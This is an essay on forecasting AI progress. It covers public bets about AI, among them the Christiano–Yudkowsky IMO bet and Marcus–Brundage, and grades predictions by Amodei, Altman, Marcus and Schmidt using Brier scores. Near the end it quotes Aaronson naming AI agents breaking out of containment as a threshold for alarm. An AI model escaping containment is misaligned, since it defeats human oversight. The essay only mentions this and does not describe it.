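If it doesn't arrive, the authors can use one of the excuses Tetlock described. Their forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and AI companies may well hold back a model or delay a training run in 2027 for many reasons. The condition is reasonable, because the authors are calling for such a slowdown and don't want their success to count as a miss. But it also makes it possible to argue in January 2028 that some delay was substantial enough to cancel the forecast. They could prevent this by publishing a second, unconditional probability.

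## Do bets and short-dated predictions work better than long scenarios?

The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes nobody substantially slows AI down, but doesn't specify who decides what counts as substantial. People who bet on a forecast usually settle such questions first, because neither side wants to risk money on terms the other can reinterpret.

In August 2026 five people took about two days on X to agree on a bet about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. Moll and MacAskill each posted a clause closing a loophole that would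 have helped the other side. Moll's sets the comparison with the earlier peak, so that a rebound from a recession won't count. MacAskill's counts only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky about whether AI will transform the economy or cause a catastrophe by 2044. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* summarizes their disagreement in a few sentences, which Caplan calls "vague poetry", and then gives the literal terms. Those terms still leave Caplan to judge whether he has lost.

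### What the odds reveal

MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, or $1 to win $4. If they give explosive growth a probability *p*, their expected profit on each dollar is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is positive only when *p* is above 20%. Moll's side can expect a profit only if *p* is below 20%. So the bet tells us that the two sides disagree about whether the chance is above or below 20%, but they could believe 21% and 19%, or 90% and 1%.

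Even that assumes a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whatever happens. If the economy grows by 15% in a year, MacAskill's side may be much richer anyway and care less about the winnings, so they would need to think the chance of such growth is well above 20% to find the bet attractive. No one has set money aside either, so only concern for their reputations would make the losers pay.

### A tax on empty talk

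In *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2012) urged Nate Silver, who was forecasting that year's American presidential election, to bet on the result and give the proceeds to charity. Tabarrok argued that people who exaggerate will lose money when they have to bet on what they say. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he adds that betting, like any tax, also reduces the supply of what it taxes, because people who expect to bet think more carefully before they speak.

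The blogger Noah Smith had arranged a set of bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. Tabarrok replied that this is seldom possible. For example, he had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and nobody else was offering odds that he could have used to offset that bet.

Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, conceded that it would tax thinking out loud, but only for people who refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Cowen also suggested that scholars' investments are their real bets. Caplan answered that investments cover a narrow range of questions and bundle them together. Someone who owns shares in Google might expect AGI soon, or might just expect the company to sell a lot of advertising.

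### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that AI will kill everybody can't collect if they're right, so when Yudkowsky and Caplan made such a bet in January 2017, Caplan paid first (Caplan, 2017). He sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

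The economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from a loan, and financially it hardly does. Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan said he saw the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates would stay below that. If the world ends, he loses his $100 whether he lent it to Yudkowsky or put it in a bank. So he comes out ahead whatever he thinks of AI, provided Yudkowsky pays.

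The bet could be better evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. If *p* is the probability of doom, someone who values a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030 gets $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), which is a good deal only if *p* is above 50%. But a person who could borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation should do that instead, since they wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended either. Yudkowsky also wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He joked that he was exploiting Caplan's winning streak to save the world, since Caplan had won all of his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016.

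One reader complained that the two men were betting "trivial sums" on the most important question of the day. Another reader in the same comments described a bet that tests Yudkowsky's views more directly. This reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. The reader can win only if both of them are alive to settle the bet, and the payout is large enough to matter.

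### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky won't name a year for superhuman AI, but he gave a probability for a smaller event. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano looked for a disagreement they could test "before the end of days", and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

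They bet "bits" of credit instead of money. Yudkowsky would earn one bit if AI won gold, because he had given that twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit if it didn't, because both of them had expected that. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. But he thought the result would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would show little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment.

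AI won gold at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025 without solving problem 6, the hardest. Christiano and Yudkowsky had used slightly different deadlines when they discussed their bet. Christiano said on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the greatest confusion was between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". One reader thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the terms, but the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

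Yudkowsky won even though he forecast that AI would probably fail. His Brier score is about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85, both worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem looks good. A former IMO medallist had told him in the comments that gold would be far easier for an AI than the hardest problem, because a contestant can win gold without solving it.

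By the time the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano ended, one reader had "lost track" of their original disagreement. The bet grew out of a long argument about whether AI would transform the economy gradually or take over suddenly. Yudkowsky had earlier named several outcomes he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky win much before the end of the world.

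### Caplan's economics exams

ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, argued that at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold, and bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that AI would not do much better by January 2029. Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five. If Barnett thinks the grading is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok. Barnett paid his $500 upfront, and they adjusted the terms for expected inflation.

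Three months later a reader gave the original exam to GPT-4, which scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even chance of As by 2029. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that base rates had "clearly failed me". He suspected at first that his own blog post had leaked into the training data, but he was convinced when the model got an A on an exam it couldn't have seen, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

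He didn't concede the bet, because he thought he had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck and because inflation was reducing what he would owe. But the bet had changed his mind nearly six years before its deadline. A more general prediction, such as "AI is overrated", would not have given his reader an exam to rerun.

It is unclear whether an A means much. When the bet began, a reader objected that AI's exam results have little to do with the skills people need at work, and the terms don't address that.

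### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, tried to avoid that objection by choosing a wide range of tasks. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten, and said that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
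- answer questions about a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges will decide. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried.

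Marcus will donate $2,000 if AI manages eight tasks, and Brundage will donate $20,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, Brundage should bet only if he thinks the chance of success is above 10/11, or 91%. Marcus should accept if he thinks the chance is anything lower, which is why they later added a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. The odds are also weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs because, according to a footnote, both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, and the winner only chooses which charities get the money. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance.

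A year into the bet, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and maybe none. Taylor checked separately in *2025 in AI predictions* and thought AI might be able to do the reading task, but not any four of the tasks. But Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The task of converting existing proofs now seems well within reach.

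The creative tasks may decide the bet. In *Hurtling through 2026*, an August 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra remarked that AI agents still wrote poorly. Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. If AI fails at Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, it has to succeed at everything else, including a "paradigm-shifting" discovery. The judges might have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Neither man has conceded, and the bet has more than a year to run.

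### What came of AI 2027's bets and bounties

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, it offered bets as well as payments for corrections and rival scenarios. A few weeks later it had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the team's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. In April 2028 he will pay $800 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right.

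Jan Kulveit's bet makes sense for the AI Futures Project only if *AI 2027* has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the earlier scenario. The team member who announced the bet called these odds "criminal" and said the team was "basically giving money away to Jan". If that was serious, this team member thought the chance was lower than one in nine. The judges will come from a list that includes Tetlock, Mowshowitz and the three best AIs at the time. They will have to compare two long stories, which is hard to do objectively when graders can't agree on single sentences.

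Many other people offered bets, but most were in effect bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team said it could bet on that only so many times before it got boring. Making the same bet with ten people would also give no more information than making it once. The team instead asked for conditional bets about what would happen if an intelligence explosion did begin.

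The bounties were more useful in the short run, because they produced paid corrections from titotal and Peter Johnson within months. The call for rival scenarios also drew an early response from the writer Yitzi, who imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delaying the explosion into the next decade. The team replied that each such shock was too unlikely to include in its story, though at least one of them would probably happen, a point nobody could have made by betting on a date.

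### Ten predictions for one year

Forecasters who have no one to bet against can get some of the benefits of betting by publishing several small predictions with near deadlines. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. In August she reviewed all ten predictions with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

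| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
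| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

In each pair, the easier task has an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and the harder one has a 20% chance. If any AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, these forecasts imply a 60% chance that AI will end the year able to do only the easier one. Such different chances make sense only if the tasks clearly differ in difficulty. Cotra admitted that she had set the video tasks too close together, because most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film may lie in making any coherent scene.

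The result was ambiguous because what Cotra wrote differed from what she meant. AI had proved new theorems, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". For the children's party, Fable guessed that AI had probably done it without anyone publicising it, but Sol disagreed and Cotra leaned towards Sol. Marcus and Brundage's rule about feasible cost would have helped here, since nobody has much reason to spend heavily on automating one party.

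Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A year earlier, she had overestimated 2025's scores on nearly every benchmark she was asked about, but underestimated the leading companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. If she had responded to the benchmark results by making her 2026 forecasts more cautious, they would have been even less accurate.

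### From one year's results to a date for AGI

Ten predictions are too few to check a forecaster's calibration. If Cotra's 80% claims really have an 80% chance and are independent, she will get exactly four out of five right with probability

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 41%.

An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" claims come true only 60% of the time has about a 26% chance of getting four out of five right. A calibrated forecaster is only about 1.6 times as likely to get that result.

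The results are even weaker evidence about AGI. Cotra had given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. She didn't think the early successes should automatically raise that figure, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 could have made the same ten predictions. In the AI Digest's survey about 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents who expected AGI soon did not tend to be more accurate than the others.

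A short-dated prediction becomes evidence about a distant event only if the forecaster has some view of how the two are connected. A scenario can explain the connection, but seldom says how strong it is. Christiano did say, before the IMO result, that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, his probability if AI failed, *x*, has to satisfy

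0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × *x* = 25%,

which makes *x* about 23.7%. Four years without a gold medal should have moved him by little more than one percentage point, and winning one should have moved him by 15. Because he published the larger figure in advance, he couldn't later dismiss the medal as a narrow success without contradicting himself.

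## Are company leaders and sceptics held to the same standard?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sells AI that writes code, so he gains if people believe that AI will soon do most programming. Gary Marcus gains readers for his newsletter when people doubt such claims. Both have made dated predictions, and both have judged their own predictions generously. But company leaders usually predict that something will happen, while sceptics predict that it won't, so the leaders' misses are much easier to notice.

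### 90% of which code?

Amodei made his best-known dated claim on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He was more tentative about the following months, saying that a year from then AI "may" be writing nearly all code.

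He gave no probability for either claim and didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and its photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month claim.

The deadline passed in September 2025. About a month later, Ryan Greenblatt graded the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees. Whether the claim was right depends on what counts as "the code".

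| What counts | Greenblatt's estimate, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| All professional programming | Well short of 90% |
| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | About 50% |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Greenblatt thought most people would take the prediction to be about merged lines of code, and on that reading he called it false. Amodei told the businessman Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

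Greenblatt minded this more than the original error. He read Amodei as giving the claim about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. He guessed that his own scepticism had earned him a little over one bit of credit, which means the miss favours him by slightly more than two to one. That is modest evidence, and a forecaster would have lost little by admitting the miss.

The share of code lines written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work it does. Anthropic's staff said in autumn 2025 that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, although it was probably writing most of the code they merged. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, the speedup would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader would have expected at least a fourfold speedup, since developers are still supposed to check what they merge.

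By the second half of 2026 AI was doing far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, not lines of code, so we can't use it to work out when any company passed 90%. Greenblatt had expected Anthropic to reach 90% nine to 15 months after Amodei spoke, which fits Todd's rule that what executives promise in six months takes six to 18.

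In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for the whole trend, which he was describing, but it is wide enough to excuse almost any miss on a forecast due in six months.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made a much larger claim in the same month, when it sent policy recommendations to the White House. Its blog post about them said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but the submission itself said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post credited the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had called 2026 possible but allowed that powerful AI might take much longer.

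Greenblatt compared these versions in November 2025, again for Redwood Research. He also found a stronger claim in the submission, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. He thought this wording implied a probability of perhaps 80%.

The definition of powerful AI is demanding. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able for example to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It must be able to do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner must also be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

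Greenblatt turned the description into a test. The prediction is false if by the start of July 2027 AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. He supposed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at 6%.

But he argued that waiting until July 2027 would be a mistake, because if Anthropic is right, everyone else needs to know sooner. Anthropic hadn't published any predictions for the months in between, so he wrote some for it. He took the schedule of *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, and worked backwards from that date.

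| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | Full automation | Practically all |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. If AI was still on the faster schedule in June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. If his forecast held, Anthropic should say it had been wrong.

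Neither schedule has turned out quite right. Greenblatt was too cautious about several things he could measure. He expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach around $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that by July 2026. He also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The AI Futures Project's November estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic is also 70%, so on Greenblatt's conversion the company would be ahead of the September row. That estimate may well be too high, as Tadepalli argued, and AI can speed up research in ways other than helping engineers.

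The task lengths give the opposite impression. OpenAI reports that in the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. The agents often need help with a day's work, so they aren't close to doing months of work alone.

Anthropic's forecast therefore looks likely to miss, though by much less than Greenblatt's 6% suggested. Powerful AI is a higher bar than the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the AI Futures Project's simpler extrapolations put even that between July 2027 and mid-2028. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Greenblatt will have beaten Anthropic on the question he scored, with a Brier score of 0.0036 against 0.25. But he had called powerful AI only "plausible" within five years, and Anthropic's claim about the end of the administration would be correct, so grading them on only one of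 these deadlines would misjudge both forecasters.

### Goals and forecasts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, avoids giving a date for AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when someone asked him on a livestream in October 2025 when it would happen, he called the term overloaded and instead gave a goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company also aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026.

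A company may sensibly set a goal that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, whereas a forecast is an estimate of how likely something is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the dates as internal goals and said that OpenAI "may be quite wrong about them". The Information nevertheless called them a "very specific prediction". This suits OpenAI, which can get the attention a forecast brings and still say, if it misses a date, that the date was only a goal. OpenAI could prevent this simply by publishing its probability of meeting each date.

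On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result.

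Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. This spending shows that researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't measure what the agents can do. The success rates, which rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, are better evidence. The frequent interventions don't count against the claim, because the definition allows for human direction. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that summer that he would pick the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks.

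By OpenAI's terms, the goal was probably met on time, and it deserves credit that Amodei's 90% claim doesn't. The second goal will be harder to judge. Interns follow directions, but in September people at OpenAI were still setting research priorities and deciding which results to pursue, and agents did hardly any high-level planning. OpenAI has until March 2028 to say how much of this work a "true" researcher must take over, and it could ask someone outside the company to judge whether it has met the goal.

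### "Not soon" is a forecast too

Marcus has published more checkable predictions than Amodei or Altman. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he sorted his forecasts into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

Marcus's predictions scored 94%, but many were easy. He said that AI would still make things up at the end of 2025, that copyright lawsuits would continue, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. He also correctly predicted that there would be no AGI in 2025, while Elon Musk wrongly guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of that year. But Kokotajlo hardly expected AGI in 2025 either, so the result doesn't show whether he or Marcus understands AI better.

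"High confidence" doesn't specify a probability. Marcus's result is consistent with both 90%, at which he should have expected about 15 hits out of 17, and 99%, at which he should have expected about 17.

Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 were riskier, and people disagree about how accurate they were. They included "no massive advance", few lasting corporate customers, modest profits, and between seven and ten models as good as GPT-4. Marcus called them all "pretty much right on the money", with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception. A critic he had asked to check them gave him 3.25 out of seven. The critic counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level and thought the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were obviously a massive advance.

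Marcus objected that he had given a test, that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint, and that it had been met. He has a good case, since in January 2024 one prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76%, and he was right to disagree. Other readers sided with him on most of the seven claims. But he worded the ones about adoption and profit so loosely that both sides could think they had won.

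Marcus admits some mistakes. He doubted that OpenAI could raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation of more than $150 billion, and he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, also reviews his old forecasts in public, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

Among his predictions for 2026, Marcus said that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. By November the AI Futures Project's team had disagreed, giving AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose Marcus's "won't" means a 95% chance of no AGI, and take 50% for the team. If 2027 ends without AGI, his Brier score is 0.0025 and the team's is 0.25. If AGI arrives, his is 0.90 and the team's is still 0.25. Unlike his prediction for 2025, this one is a real test, because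 his opponents now expect something different.

Some of his other claims can't be scored. He predicted that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble", but nobody can say when that prediction should count as wrong.

### Schmidt's mathematicians

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a technology investor, said on the podcast Moonshots (2025) in July 2025 that AI "worldclass mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. He expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years. Todd reports that Marcus called the mathematics forecast "pure fantasy".

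On 19 July 2026, two days after the anniversary of the podcast's release, AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had checked the result by the next morning. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. But Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI still wasn't better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because otherwise its speed would have produced many more results.

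Many more AI results in mathematics soon followed. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). A month later it released 372 papers at once, which Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

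Nobody could still call Schmidt's forecast a fantasy, though a strict grader could say that he was a few weeks early, or that a world-class mathematician also chooses problems and builds theories. If we read Marcus's "pure fantasy" as a 2% chance and count Schmidt's forecast as correct, Marcus's Brier score on it is 0.96.

Marcus hasn't said so. In October, he complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system would be any good outside mathematics. In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he called that proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and that they had relied on Lean, software that checks proofs, and its huge library of existing mathematics. Few other fields have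 anything similar. He also pointed out that he had predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He did not return to Schmidt's forecast in either post.

Marcus's point about other fields is good, but Schmidt had made much the same point on the podcast. Schmidt expected mathematics and programming to go first because a computer can practise them endlessly without data from the outside world. Marcus had therefore accepted one of the main reasons for Schmidt's forecast and still dismissed the date. Like Amodei, Marcus recalled the prediction that had come true and left out the one that hadn't.

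Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has lost patience with sceptics who change the test every time AI passes it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved a Millennium Problem. Someone who says "wake me up when that happens" has made a testable claim, and should change their mind when it does.

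Cautious people can still make dated predictions. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao, who had started out as a sceptic, predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder judged him right.

### Who keeps the score?

Several websites grade the predictions of leaders and sceptics, since neither group grades itself reliably. AI Forecast Ledger is one of the more careful. It states how it will grade each claim, links to dated evidence and logs its own changes of verdict. It also has two AI models check verdicts "blind", though one is Grok, from Musk's company, and Musk is among the people the site grades.

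By mid-August 2026 the website had settled five forecasts, and only Yudkowsky's, on the Mathematical Olympiad, was right. The misses were Hinton's, Amodei's and Musk's claims and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The 80% failure rate mostly reflects the website's preference for attention-grabbing predictions, rather than how often people who expect rapid progress are wrong. If it had listed Marcus's 17 predictions instead, it could have reported that nearly all of them were right.

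Timing makes the comparison more uneven, because a forecast that something will happen by 2025 fails as soon as 2025 ends without it. The ledger also lists a claim by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that human-level AI is about a decade away, which can't fail until human-level AI arrives. Such a ledger will therefore record mostly optimists' misses for the first several years, even if the optimists turn out to be closer to the truth.

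Other scorekeepers are less careful about wording. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) marks Amodei's 90% claim as unmet, and omits the "may" from his prediction about AI writing essentially all code within a year. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* lists Marcus's 2022 claim that language models will hit a wall unless somebody finds a fundamentally new approach. It gives the target date as "Ongoing" and the verdict as "Partially Correct". Marcus's claim therefore has no deadline, while Amodei's had one of six months. Scorekeepers would be fairer if they asked sceptics for a deadline before listing their claims, and recorded beside every bold claim what its critics expected instead.

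### What a bad record costs

Missing a date doesn't seem to have hurt any of these people much. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline, but its customers were paying for a product and probably wouldn't have stopped using Claude because its maker had been too optimistic about it. Marcus had 50,000 subscribers at the end of 2024 despite his mistake about investors, and Hinton, as we have seen, also did well.

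Greenblatt wrote that he would no longer put much weight on Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple facts, although he still believed precise claims in Anthropic's official documents. Losing trust in this way could matter more to Anthropic than losing a few sales, because part of its plan for avoiding a catastrophe depends on officials believing it when it says how dangerous its AI has become.

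Greenblatt also worried that criticism like his would discourage company leaders from making specific predictions, so he praised Amodei for having made one and promised to praise others who did. He asked Anthropic for more predictions, covering the next three to 12 months, about which engineering tasks AI would be able to do alone and how much it would speed up the company's engineers. Marcus's list of predictions for 2025, which has a deadline and three levels of confidence, is closer to what Greenblatt wanted than anything he could find from Amodei.
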